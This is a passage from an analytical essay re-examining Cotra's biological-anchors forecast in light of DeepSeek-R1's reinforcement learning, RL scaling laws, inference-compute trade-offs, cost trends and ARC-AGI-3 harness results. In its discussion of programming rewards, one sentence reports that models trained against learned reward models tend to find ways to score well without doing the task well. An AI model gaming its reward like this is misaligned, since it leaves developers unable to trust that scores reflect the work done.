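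Without the six hypotheses, Yudkowsky has very little left to criticize. Under the remaining formula, a project can train a transformative model once it can afford the computation the model needs. This is hard to dispute if computation is the only obstacle, but the formula yields no date until someone specifies how much computation is needed.

Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, replied that he read Yudkowsky's deeper claim as being that nobody can know how much computation transformative AI needs until they are close to building it, and that removing the biological anchors doesn't provide that knowledge. Kokotajlo's reply answers the charge that the framework commits its users to one way of building AI, but it doesn't answer this claim. Kokotajlo did have some basis for his own probabilities, since he said he drew on the anchors and other considerations. But to the extent that he relied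 on the anchors, he also relied on the comparison with biology that Yudkowsky rejected.

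## Does the definition admit reinforcement learning on reasoning?

Cotra's definition probably covers reinforcement learning on written reasoning. The networks and the type of learning algorithm already existed in 2020, and she described closely related methods in Part 3. But she thought researchers might need until 2030 or 2040 to make full use of such ideas, so she gave them little weight in her estimate of the 2020 training requirement.

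### Training a reasoning model

Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained one of the first openly available reasoning models. They started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a transformer that had learned to predict the next token from 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. It is a mixture-of-experts network with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion take part in processing each token. They turned it into a reasoning model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero by repeating these steps:

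1. The training program picks 32 questions whose answers a computer can check, such as maths problems with one final answer or programming problems with test cases.
2. The model writes 16 attempts at each question. Each attempt must contain some reasoning followed by an answer, but nobody specifies how the model should reason.
3. A program scores each attempt. A correct answer earns points, and so does using the required format. The quality of the reasoning doesn't affect the score.
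4. The program compares each score with the average for the same question.
5. Gradient descent makes the tokens in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. Limits on each update keep the model from changing too much at once.

The weight of attempt $i$ in the last step is

$$w_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

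where $r_i$ is its score. Suppose that 4 of the 16 attempts score 1 and the rest score 0. Each successful attempt then gets a weight of about 1.73, and each failed one about −0.58. If all 16 get the same score, the model learns nothing from that question, so training depends on questions that the model gets right some of the time.

DeepSeek ran 10,400 of these steps, or 5.3 million attempts. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek gave it no worked examples to copy at this stage. Its attempts became longer during training, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common as it began to check and revise its own work.

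R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. The company made the final model, DeepSeek-R1, by first training the base model on a few thousand examples that were easier to read and repeating the reinforcement learning. It then trained on about 800,000 selected answers and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning, which also rewarded helpful and harmless replies.

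### How far more computation helps

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, studied how performance improves as this kind of training continues. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on maths problems and tracked how often it solved 1,000 problems they had held back. Its score followed an S-shaped curve:

$$Q(C) = Q_0 + \frac{Q_{\max} - Q_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

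Here $C$ is the computation used for reinforcement learning, $Q_0$ is the starting score, and $Q_{\max}$ is the ceiling. The model has made half of its possible gain when $C$ reaches $C_{\text{mid}}$, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is. If $B$ is 1, the model makes two thirds of the possible gain at twice $C_{\text{mid}}$ and 91% at ten times $C_{\text{mid}}$.

In the largest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the results up to 100,000. (A GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour.) Most of the design choices Khatri and colleagues tested changed only how fast the model approached its ceiling, but a few changed the ceiling. For example, using more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%.

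This matters for Cotra's definition because more computation can't make up for a training method's low ceiling. One method could therefore require a finite amount of computation while a very similar one requires an infinite amount. But each ceiling applies to one model and one set of training problems. A larger model had a higher ceiling, and the hypothetical project in Cotra's definition could use a larger model.

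It is also unclear whether the ceilings are real. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-shaped curve with a log-linear one, in which each doubling of computation adds the same number of points. Both fit the observed training of a 14-billion-parameter model well, so the S-shaped curve's good fit doesn't show that progress will level off. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that the best model size grows as a power of the training computation. Cotra's formula relies on such regularities, although hers came mostly from models that predict text.

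Reinforcement learning also depends heavily on pre-training, the training that comes before it. According to *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), models that predict text better reach higher scores with the same amount of reinforcement learning, and models trained on more text improve faster. A project therefore can't simply replace pre-training with more reinforcement learning.

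### What Cotra foresaw

Cotra discussed six ways to shorten the effective horizon length, the amount of experience a model needs on average for one useful data point. DeepSeek's training includes methods similar to four of them.

| Way to shorten the horizon | Cotra's illustration | Closest counterpart in DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| People give quick feedback or demonstrations that stand in for long-term results | Adults approve when children do their homework | People rewrote and checked examples of reasoning |
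| The model combines short reasoning steps into long chains, then learns to imitate the result | AlphaZero and expert iteration | The model trained on its own correct answers |
| Skills learned on short tasks carry over to longer ones | Arithmetic on longer and longer numbers | None |
| Long behaviours are simple enough to learn from few examples | An agent finds walking hard to learn, but "keep going left" easy | A few million attempts followed trillions of tokens of text |
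| The work comes in short episodes | An investor assesses one company after another | Maths and programming problems |
| The model stops acting while the results of its actions unfold | None | None |

The second row, expert iteration, is the closest match. A slow process, such as a search through many moves, finds a better answer than the model would give immediately. The model then learns to give that answer directly, which makes the next search more effective. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go this way. Cotra suggested doing the same with the short verbal steps people use when they think through a decision.

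One stage of DeepSeek-R1's training works much like this. An intermediate version of the model wrote several answers to each question, and DeepSeek kept the correct ones and trained on them. But the main procedure, which produced R1-Zero, is simpler. The model writes whole chains of reasoning, and training reinforces the ones that reach a correct answer, rather than teaching the model to imitate the result of a search.

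DeepSeek also tried a tree search modelled on AlphaZero, but Guo and colleagues report that they couldn't get it to improve the model repeatedly. Text has far more possible continuations than chess, and training a network to judge unfinished reasoning was hard. They also tried scoring individual steps, but the benefits didn't justify the extra computation. Cotra had therefore named the right family of methods, even though DeepSeek couldn't get the most famous one, AlphaZero's, to work.

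Cotra's sketch of how to train programming models was more accurate. She suggested reinforcement learning with rewards based on whether code runs and passes unit tests, which are small programs that check other code. The model might write some of the tests. DeepSeek rewarded code that passed test cases, and for about 7,600 competition problems it had an earlier model write the programs that generate the test cases. However, Cotra imagined a separate model that learned to predict rewards from these signals and others. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because during long training a model tends to find ways to score well without doing the task well.

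Cotra offered the programming example as evidence that models trained on short tasks could do useful work. She didn't claim that the same training would produce a transformative model, so the fact that she anticipated the technique doesn't show that she accounted for its effects in her estimate.

### Could a team starting in 2020 have found it?

Cotra's definition gives a team 2–5 years to develop methods, with as much computation as it needs. The main ingredients of DeepSeek's method were available at the start of that period, since the transformer and PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, both date from 2017. DeepSeek used a newer algorithm called GRPO, which simplifies PPO by removing the second network that predicts scores. But when Guo and colleagues compared the two on a set of maths problems, a carefully tuned PPO did nearly as well, so a team in 2020 could probably have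 managed without GRPO.

The next developments came within about two years of Cotra's draft. In 2022, researchers found that language models solve more problems when prompted to write out intermediate steps. The same year, other researchers trained a model on its own chains of reasoning, using those that led to correct answers.

A shortage of computation may explain why nobody got further sooner. DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, and it didn't meaningfully improve their AIME scores. It worked once they moved to models with 32 billion parameters or more. A researcher with a small model in 2020 might have seen the same failure and given up, whereas the team in Cotra's definition could have trained a larger one. (Size isn't everything, since DeepSeek later got good results from a 7-billion-parameter model that specialised in maths.)

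R1-Zero's reinforcement learning was cheap, taking 101,000 GPU-hours, or about $202,000 at $2 an hour. Khatri and colleagues estimate that it used 3.75% as much computation as pre-training. Pre-training took about 3.3e24 FLOP by the usual rule of six FLOP per active parameter per token, so the reinforcement learning would have taken roughly 1e23 FLOP, about as much as AlphaStar. Companies could afford that in 2020, but pre-training the base model took about thirty times as much computation.

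The case against admitting the method is serious. In July 2020 nobody had shown that rewarding correct final answers would teach a language model to reason at length. The whole field then took more than four years to release a reasoning model, though it had far more people than the single team in Cotra's definition. Several plausible approaches failed along the way. Once a method has worked, it is also easy to think it had been within reach, especially when it is this simple.

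The case for admitting reinforcement learning on reasoning seems stronger than the case against, because the important precursors had appeared by 2022 and the definition removes the main obstacle, the small size of the models. But the answer depends on how much time the team gets. Five years would probably have been enough, though in two years the team might have developed only the precursors.

If the definition admits reinforcement learning on reasoning, the method belongs in the 2020 training requirement, most naturally as more weight on short horizons. Moving weight there from the medium horizon greatly reduces the requirement, because the short-horizon median is about 3,000 times lower. A forecaster who considers the method a later discovery should count it as algorithmic progress instead.

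### How long is the effective horizon in this training?

Reinforcement learning on reasoning, considered on its own, has a fairly long horizon because the model gets only one score per attempt, whereas in pre-training it gets feedback on every token. At a human pace of about four tokens a second, an attempt of 10,000 tokens lasts around 40 minutes, and one at DeepSeek's final limit of 65,536 tokens lasts four and a half hours. Both fall in Cotra's medium band, which starts at 17 minutes.

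Cotra's formula uses the average over all the training a model needs. In her example of the walking agent, she calculated it as

$$H = \frac{N \times 1 + M \times L}{N + M}$$

where $N$ is the number of short data points, $M$ is the number of long ones, and $L$ is how many times longer the long ones are. For R1-Zero, $N$ is 14.8 trillion tokens and $M$ is 5.3 million attempts. If the attempts averaged 10,000 tokens, $H$ is 1.004 tokens, a fraction of a second. The reinforcement learning barely changes the average.

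If every data point had to be a full attempt, Cotra's formula would predict that a model with 671 billion parameters needs about 5 trillion attempts. At 10,000 tokens each, that is 5e16 tokens, more than 3,000 times as many as DeepSeek used in pre-training. In practice a few million attempts were enough, because the model had already learned most of what it needed by predicting text.

In maths and programming, this is good evidence for the view some researchers gave Cotra, that predicting what comes next would take up most of the training computation.

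The number of long data points may matter more than their length. If a model could learn to do week-long tasks from the same 5.3 million attempts, each attempt would take 2.4 million tokens at four tokens a second. The attempts would total 1.3e13 tokens, slightly fewer than DeepSeek used in pre-training, and the average horizon would be about two tokens. If each attempt lasted a year, the average horizon would be about 46 tokens, or 11 seconds, which is still in Cotra's short band.

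Nobody knows whether so few attempts would be enough. A program can check answers to maths and programming problems, which makes each attempt unusually informative. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness was hard to determine. For tasks such as writing, where it could not score answers reliably, it trained on examples made with human help and used only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues consider scaling the method to such tasks an open problem.

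Cotra's main reason for expecting long horizons is that evolution selected people over whole lifetimes for the ability to learn efficiently. DeepSeek-R1 is weak evidence about this, because a high score on competition problems doesn't show that a model can learn a new job over several months.

Developers have also greatly increased their use of reinforcement learning. According to Khatri and colleagues, the computation OpenAI used for it rose more than tenfold between o1 and its successor o3, and xAI's rose similarly between Grok 3 and Grok 4. This alone wouldn't make the average horizon long, because the average would still be only two tokens if reinforcement learning used as many tokens as pre-training.

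### What counts as training computation?

The attempts a model writes during training count toward the 2020 report's training requirement, because Cotra's formula includes them in the experience the model needs. The model produces them with the same forward passes it uses to answer a customer, but they are part of the training run.

Reinforcement learning on reasoning costs more than its FLOP count suggests. If R1-Zero's attempts averaged 10,000 tokens, its reinforcement learning needed roughly 1% as many FLOP as pre-training. Yet it took 3.75% as many GPU-hours. Generating text one token at a time leaves much of a processor's capacity unused. In Cotra's model, this lowers the number of FLOP a dollar buys without raising the training requirement.

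The computation used to check the attempts is harder to fit into the definition. Cotra expected running the training environment to take much less computation than running the model, and her formula has no term for it. Her expectation is clearly right for maths, where a program only has to compare two answers.

It is less clear for agentic training, in which a model takes many steps, such as editing files, running programs and searching the web. If a server performing 1e12 operations a second takes ten minutes to test a piece of software, the test uses 6e14 operations. A model the size of DeepSeek-R1 uses about 7e14 FLOP to write a 10,000-token attempt, so testing the attempt takes nearly as much computation as writing it, although learning from it takes several times more.

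Cotra's assumption becomes safer as models grow. Her brain-scale network performs 1e16 FLOP per subjective second, so the same test would take less computation than the network uses in a tenth of a subjective second. The assumption is less safe when the environment contains other large models. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) counts the computation spent on scoring separately, because models that judge answers or individual reasoning steps also use computation. A judge as large as the model in training that reads each attempt once adds about a quarter to the total. A judge that writes its own long reasoning could add much more.

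The time spent waiting for each attempt to be evaluated is a bigger problem than computation. Guo and colleagues did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because these evaluations took so long. DeepSeek-R1 solved 49.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, compared with 42.0% for DeepSeek-V3, the company's earlier model without this training. On the AIME, a mathematics exam, DeepSeek-R1 scored twice as high as DeepSeek-V3.

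This would be worse in the long-horizon training Cotra imagined, where the model might have to run 1,000 times faster than a person. A ten-minute test would then take a week of the model's subjective time. Her suggestion of letting a task play out while the model does nothing saves computation but not time. The same is true of laboratory experiments, which Guo and colleagues hope future models will use to check their answers. Cotra's assumption about the environment may therefore be right about FLOP but still understate the difficulty of long training runs.

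### Who pays for generated data?

Generating DeepSeek's 800,000 training examples took only 5,000 GPU-hours. DeepSeek-R1's training compute should include those hours and the compute used for the reinforcement learning that produced the model that generated most of the examples.

Training compute is harder to account for when one model is trained on another's answers, which researchers call distillation. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model on R1's answers and compared it with a model of the same size trained with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The distilled model did significantly better on every benchmark tested. Its own training took little compute, but it depended on R1, a much larger model that had already learned to reason.

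The 2020 training requirement should include the compute used to train the larger model. Cotra's team starts with what the field had in 2020, so it would have to train any teacher it needed. Distillation also can't make the first transformative model take little compute if the method needs a transformative teacher. A group of weaker teachers might be enough, but their training would count too.

In later years a project may be able to use a teacher model that somebody else has trained, such as R1, which DeepSeek has released for anyone to download. The project then needs less compute for its own training. A researcher who compares only the FLOP used to train each year's models will mistake some of this reduction for better algorithms.

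The problem can arise even without deliberate distillation. Guo and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3's pre-training data included many web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek-V3 may therefore have benefited from computation that isn't counted as part of its own training. To check whether their method depended on these answers, they also used it to train a maths model that had been released in August 2024, before o1-preview. The trained model solved 22.3% of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 9.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, so reinforcement learning doesn't need examples from an earlier reasoning model.

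Searching for a good method also takes computation. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, of which their largest training run took only 100,000. Cotra's formula compares the budget with a single training run, so it leaves out such experiments.

### METR's time horizon is a different quantity

METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, reports a "time horizon" for each model. This is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. It describes what a trained model can do, whereas Cotra's effective horizon length concerns how developers train a model. The two are easy to confuse because both are amounts of time and concern long tasks.

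A model can have a long time horizon even if its training had a short effective horizon. R1-Zero's effective horizon was about one token, yet it solved problems that take a good student several minutes. Conversely, a developer could train a model on year-long tasks and end up with one that fails at every task.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that METR's results rule out Cotra's short-horizon hypothesis, because models can already do most tasks that take people seconds and are still not transformative. But the results can't rule it out, because the hypothesis concerns a brain-scale network and nobody has trained a model with anywhere near the median compute it requires.

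The retrospective also expresses doubt that transformative AI needs a horizon of years, because most projects are shorter or can be split up. This point is more relevant to training, since developers could split up training tasks in the same way. But it doesn't address Cotra's concern that models might need long training episodes to learn how to learn efficiently.

In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, as updated in May 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. The estimate is only a lower bound because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. If most of the model's training consisted of predicting text, a model can learn to do tasks lasting many hours without getting most of its training from episodes of that length. This would support an effective horizon shorter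 than the horizons in Cotra's medium and long hypotheses.

METR's figures don't show how much training on long attempts the model needed. Its developer may have used millions of attempts that each lasted hours, or just a few thousand. To estimate the effective horizon, a forecaster would need to know how many attempts the developer used at each length and how much the longest ones contributed. Sixteen hours of human work is also much shorter than the subjective year at the middle of Cotra's long band, and success on a well-defined task doesn't show that a model can learn an unfamiliar occupation.

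## Does the definition admit computation spent on answering?

Cotra's definition allows a model to think for a long time before it answers, but her calculation has no variable for thinking time. A model counts as transformative if many copies of it would bring about the economic acceleration, however long each copy spends on a task. If a small model could do the work by reasoning for an hour while a larger one answers at once, the 2020 training requirement would be the computation needed to train the small model, because the requirement is the minimum over all available methods. The only limit on thinking time comes from Cotra's description of a virtual worker that costs about as much as a person.

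Cotra's estimate starts from a fixed amount of computation for running the model, about 1e16 FLOP per subjective second. She started there because computation seemed to her more "fundamental" than the number of parameters and easier to compare across designs. This figure helps determine the size of the training run and has no other role in the forecast. The probability of transformative AI is therefore the same whether a company would pay $1,000 or one cent for an answer, as long as it can afford the same training run.

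The cost of running a finished model hardly matters to a forecast centred on 2050, so leaving it out was a reasonable simplification for Cotra, but it could matter a good deal to a forecast centred on 2030. A training run at the short-horizon median of 1e31 FLOP uses as much computation as running the finished model for 1e15 subjective seconds, or 32 million years. A company with enough computers to do that training in a year could run 32 million copies at human speed for the next year. One hour of the model's work takes 3.6e19 FLOP, which would have cost $360 at Cotra's 2020 price. It costs about $9.50 at the price she later estimated for 2025, and would cost 15 cents by 2040 if prices kept halving every two and a half years.

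### A model that thinks for 30,000 tokens

Suppose a reasoning model uses 200 billion parameters for each token and writes 30,000 tokens before it answers. At two FLOP per parameter per token, it spends

$$2 \times (2 \times 10^{11}) \times 30{,}000 = 1.2 \times 10^{16} \text{ FLOP}$$

Cotra's transformative model would spend that much in about one subjective second. But at her three or four words per subjective second, the reasoning lasts about two hours. A forecaster can therefore record the same computation as two hours of thought by a small model or as one second of thought by a model that does as much arithmetic as Cotra's. Her training formula gives very different results for the two:

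| | Two hours of thought | One second of thought | Cotra's brain-scale network |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per subjective second | 1.6e12 | 1.2e16 | 1e16 |
| Parameters | 2e11 | 2e11 | 3e14 |
| FLOP per parameter per subjective second | 8 | 60,000 | 30 |
| Training FLOP with a 32-second horizon | 1e26 | 7e29 | 2e32 |

If the forecaster records two hours, the formula gives a believable amount of training compute, a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. But the model's running compute is then about 1/6,000 of the amount Cotra derived from the brain. Her forecast treats such a model as far too small to be transformative, even if it computes for longer before answering.

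If the forecaster records one second, the model matches the brain-based estimate of computation per second but no longer resembles a network of 2020. Cotra expected between 0.1 and 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, and this model uses 60,000. That ratio is closer to those of the compact networks in the genome hypothesis, which she doubted researchers could design quickly, but here the designers only had to let an ordinary network run many times before answering. The training computation in this column is also far too high, because the formula assumes that the model uses as much computation for every second of its training experience as it does when answering. In pre-training, a model makes only one forward pass per token, so the formula would need separate figures for computation per second in training and in answering.

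The two-hour reading fits Cotra's text better. Her remark that researchers can choose how many forward passes a model makes per second is about speed. It doesn't support the other reading, because a faster model still uses the same number of FLOP per subjective second. A model's written reasoning is also more like the verbal steps people take when they think through a decision than like what a brain does in a single second.

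Recording the time this way also shows when long reasoning is a gain that the forecast leaves out. Cotra compares models with people, who also take time to think, so her comparison already covers a model that spends two subjective hours on a problem that takes a person two hours. But a model that spends two hours on something a person does in a minute is making up for its smaller size with about 120 times as much thinking, and the forecast has no way to include that.

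### Exchanging training for thinking

Researchers had begun to measure this trade-off before the first reasoning models appeared. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, compared techniques that reduce computation in either training or inference by increasing it in the other. For example, a developer can use less computation in training and ask the model to write out its reasoning. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* explains the reverse, in which a developer trains a smaller model on more data than would normally be efficient. Training then takes more computation, but each answer takes less. Villalobos and Atkinson's rule of thumb was that a technique could save about one order of magnitude of training computation in return for one or two orders of magnitude more computation per answer.

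In 2024 Snell and colleagues found that a smaller model could beat a larger one on difficult reasoning problems if the computation used for answering was allocated well. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which cites this result, adds that such gains depend on the task and on how the system searches for answers and checks them. *Kinetics* (2025) criticises these early studies for largely ignoring the time needed to move data in and out of memory. The omission is serious because memory often limits a processor when it generates text one token at a time. An estimate in FLOP can therefore understate the resources that long answers require.

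Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, asked how developers should train a model if they know in advance how much computation it will have for answering. They studied the simplest way of spending more, which is to let the model try the same question several times. If it has a chance $p$ of success on each attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in $k$ attempts is

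$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

A 1-billion-parameter model can make 70 attempts with the computation that a 70-billion-parameter model uses on one. If the smaller model has a 5% chance of success on each attempt, it has a 97% chance of getting at least one right. If it has no chance of success on any attempt, the extra attempts don't help.

Roberts and colleagues fitted scaling laws to 106 models with between 5 million and 901 million parameters. When they counted the computation spent on answering, the best model was much smaller than it would be under the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter, and was trained on far more data for its size. They then trained models of this kind from scratch. These did better than conventionally trained models given the same amount of computation for answering, and still did better after further training on examples.

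This affects Cotra's formula, in which the number of parameters alone determines how much data a model needs. According to Roberts and colleagues, the best amount of data also depends on how developers plan to use the model. But all their models were tiny by current standards, and their tasks were simple. They counted a question as solved if any attempt was right, without requiring the system to identify which one. A program can often pick out the right attempt in mathematics or coding, but it could not do this for most of a virtual worker's job.

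Ruiloba Portilla (2026) provides data on much larger models in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*. He grouped published results by the models' training computation and looked at how many tokens the best models in each group needed to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Models trained with about 1e25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and models trained with about 1e24 FLOP needed 1.6 million. He describes the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but those two numbers differ by a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude.

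The increase in computation spent on answering may be even smaller when measured in FLOP rather than tokens. If a model trained with a tenth of the computation has about a third as many parameters, each token takes a third as much computation, so 14 times as many tokens take only about five times as many FLOP. But these comparisons are between different companies' models released at different times, so better methods may explain part of the apparent effect of training.

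The exchange also has limits, because in every release period Ruiloba Portilla examined, scores stopped rising after some number of tokens, and models with more training scored higher at any given number. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, had raised the possibility that extra thinking could make a model trained with 1e24 FLOP perform like one trained with 1e27. Even if the GPQA exchange rate held throughout, that would take about 3,000 times as many tokens, and the scores level off long before that. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* similarly estimates that in many cases developers can exchange training for answering over a few orders of magnitude at most.

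Results also vary by task. Ruiloba Portilla compared two OpenAI models released on the same day, one trained with nine times as much computation as the other. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from each extra token as the smaller one. On tau2-bench, an easier benchmark, the smaller model gained more. The larger model's advantage tended to be greatest on the harder benchmarks. If that pattern continues, extra thinking is a poor substitute for extra training when the work is as hard as what a transformative model would have to do.

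### Does the cost of long answers last?

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, distinguishes the computation a developer uses to run a model for customers from the computation the developer uses in a training programme. Cotra's requirement already includes attempts that a model writes during training. The dispute over cost concerns the computation used to run the model for customers, which someone has to pay for every time the model does a task.

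Ord argues that this creates a lasting burden, for two reasons according to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). First, reinforcement learning improves models mainly by teaching them to make good use of longer outputs, so users benefit only if they pay for those outputs. Second, reinforcement learning needs about 10,000 times more training computation to raise scores as much as 100 times more computation spent on answering.

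Ord took the second part from two charts that OpenAI published with o1. On the AIME, 100 times more thinking raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. The training curve is roughly half as steep, so a developer would need two 100-fold increases in reinforcement learning, or 10,000 times as much, to match the improvement from 100 times more thinking. Epoch AI replies that the charts contain few points and that OpenAI removed the numbers from their horizontal axes. It also says that better training methods can more than double the slope, and that OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was a small part of the budget. The factor of 10,000 seems too weakly supported for a long-term forecast.

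Epoch AI accepts most of the first part but disputes that the burden lasts. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or fivefold when annualized. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that such costs generally fall five- to tenfold a year. A task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it might cost $500 two years later. Ruiloba Portilla found that the cost of reaching a given score on a broad index fell much faster, by a median factor of 73 a year, but his estimates ranged from 27 to 32,000 depending on how he weighted the data.

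The cost of useful work may have fallen less than these trends suggest. Small models trained on the answers of larger ones do especially well on benchmarks but tend to be less reliable on other tasks. Epoch AI also thinks that models below a certain size probably can't be capable general agents, however well developers train them.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score had dropped very fast, but that much of the progress in the highest scores had come from models that were more expensive to use. For Cotra's forecast, the price of using the best models matters at first, because the first transformative model will by definition be among them. How quickly the price of that ability then falls determines how soon companies can afford to run the model everywhere.

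A higher cost per task doesn't necessarily mean that models are using computation less efficiently. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that models now attempt bigger tasks, which would also take a person more work. In a separate analysis, Redwood Research estimates that frontier models complete tasks at their 50% time horizon for about 3% of what a person would charge, and that this share hasn't risen as the tasks have grown longer. That is good evidence against a cost barrier today, although about half the attempts at this horizon fail and someone has to check which ones succeeded. It also suggests that users could pay about thirty times as much per task before a person became cheaper.

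### Tools and harnesses

A model's performance also depends on the software around it, often called a scaffold or harness. The harness passes the model its instructions, carries out the actions the model outputs, and determines what information from earlier steps stays available to it. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation published an unusually clear example in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, with two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal.

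The Standard harness works the same way for every company's models, and lets a model keep only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations to fit. Costs are per full test, rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
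|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Astra's parameters and training were the same in every test. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 34 points higher on the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to none than on the Standard harness with maximum effort. In games solved with both harnesses, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens. The improvement therefore can't have come from more reasoning. The forecast should account for harnesses separately from the length of a model's reasoning.

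It's less clear that the Provider Adapter gave Astra a new ability. The Standard harness may simply have discarded much of the model's reasoning, in which case the adapter removed a handicap. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar effect for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, after OpenAI let it retain its reasoning and condense long conversations. ARC Prize also cautions that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most work.

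Forecasters can easily mistake a change of harness, the software surrounding a model, for progress in training. TNW describes how a comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% circulated widely, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness. This is still far above Sol's score, but a forecaster who uses 99.9% attributes to training a gain that came partly from the harness.

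In a third harness, called PRO-LONG, Astra could also write and run programs. For a maze game with guards and moving patrols, it wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat, predict the patrols, and check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the people it had tested had no such help.

Cotra's definition permits tools. A virtual worker who does whatever a person can do remotely has to use a computer, and the team in her thought experiment has two to five years to write software for it. Running a maze solver takes almost no computation compared with running the model. Her comparison with the brain arguably includes tools already, since the people whose work the model would take over have notebooks, calculators and search engines. Ordinary tools would then only give the model what they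 have. A harness lowers the requirement below Cotra's estimate only if it supplies something a brain-scale network would otherwise have to learn in training, and nobody has measured how much training that would save.

### What the affordability calculation would need

To include thinking and tools, a forecaster has to let the training requirement depend on how the model will run, and then check that somebody can afford to run it. Let $q$ be the computation the model spends on a task, as a multiple of what it would spend by thinking for as long as a person. Let $T$ be the factor by which tools and harnesses reduce the training needed. For a year $Y$, the two conditions are

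$$\frac{R(q)}{A_Y \times T} \le F_Y \times S_Y \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{q \times c}{F_Y} \le w$$

$R(q)$ is the 2020 training requirement for a model that runs at multiple $q$, $c$ is the FLOP it would use for an hour's work when $q$ is 1, and $w$ is the most an employer would pay for that hour. The other symbols are defined as in Cotra's formula. As $q$ rises, $R(q)$ falls until extra thinking stops helping. Cotra's forecast in effect sets $q$ and $T$ to 1 and omits the second condition.

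If the first condition affects Cotra's forecast at all, it makes the forecast too late. A project that can choose how long its model thinks can always choose $q = 1$, so this choice can't raise the training requirement. If users can pay thirty times more per task, and each tenfold cut in training compute requires 14 to 25 times more thinking, the requirement falls by a factor of roughly 11 to 19. That brings the date forward by about three years at the rates of progress Cotra assumed for the years after 2025, or by little more than one year at the faster rates in Epoch AI's data. This rough estimate probably overstates the reduction, because it applies a trade-off measured on science questions to a whole occupation, and bigger models gain more from thinking on harder tasks.

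If we count only the thinking, this estimate supports the judgement in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that the effect was probably too small to explain Cotra's late date. A factor of 11 to 19 is little more than one order of magnitude, and her distribution covers 22.

The second condition could make Cotra's date too early, because a company might train a transformative model but be unable to run enough copies to transform anything. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* includes an estimate that the memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million frontier-model agents at once. If each copy of the transformative model needed ten times as much computation as one of those agents, that would leave between 3 and 17 million copies. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* argues that a shortage is likely near if current trends continue, especially for agents that have to keep a lot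 of text in view, and that it would raise the price of the best models.

Such a delay would probably be short. If the first transformative model cost thirty times as much as the people it replaced, and its cost fell five to ten times a year, it would match their wages in about two years or less. Building enough hardware might take longer. For dates around 2050, when running the model would be almost free on Cotra's price trend, the second condition hardly matters, and the omission makes her forecast slightly too late. For dates before about 2030, the two effects are similar in size, and it's hard to say which is larger.

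## Can a halving time express what reasoning methods gained?

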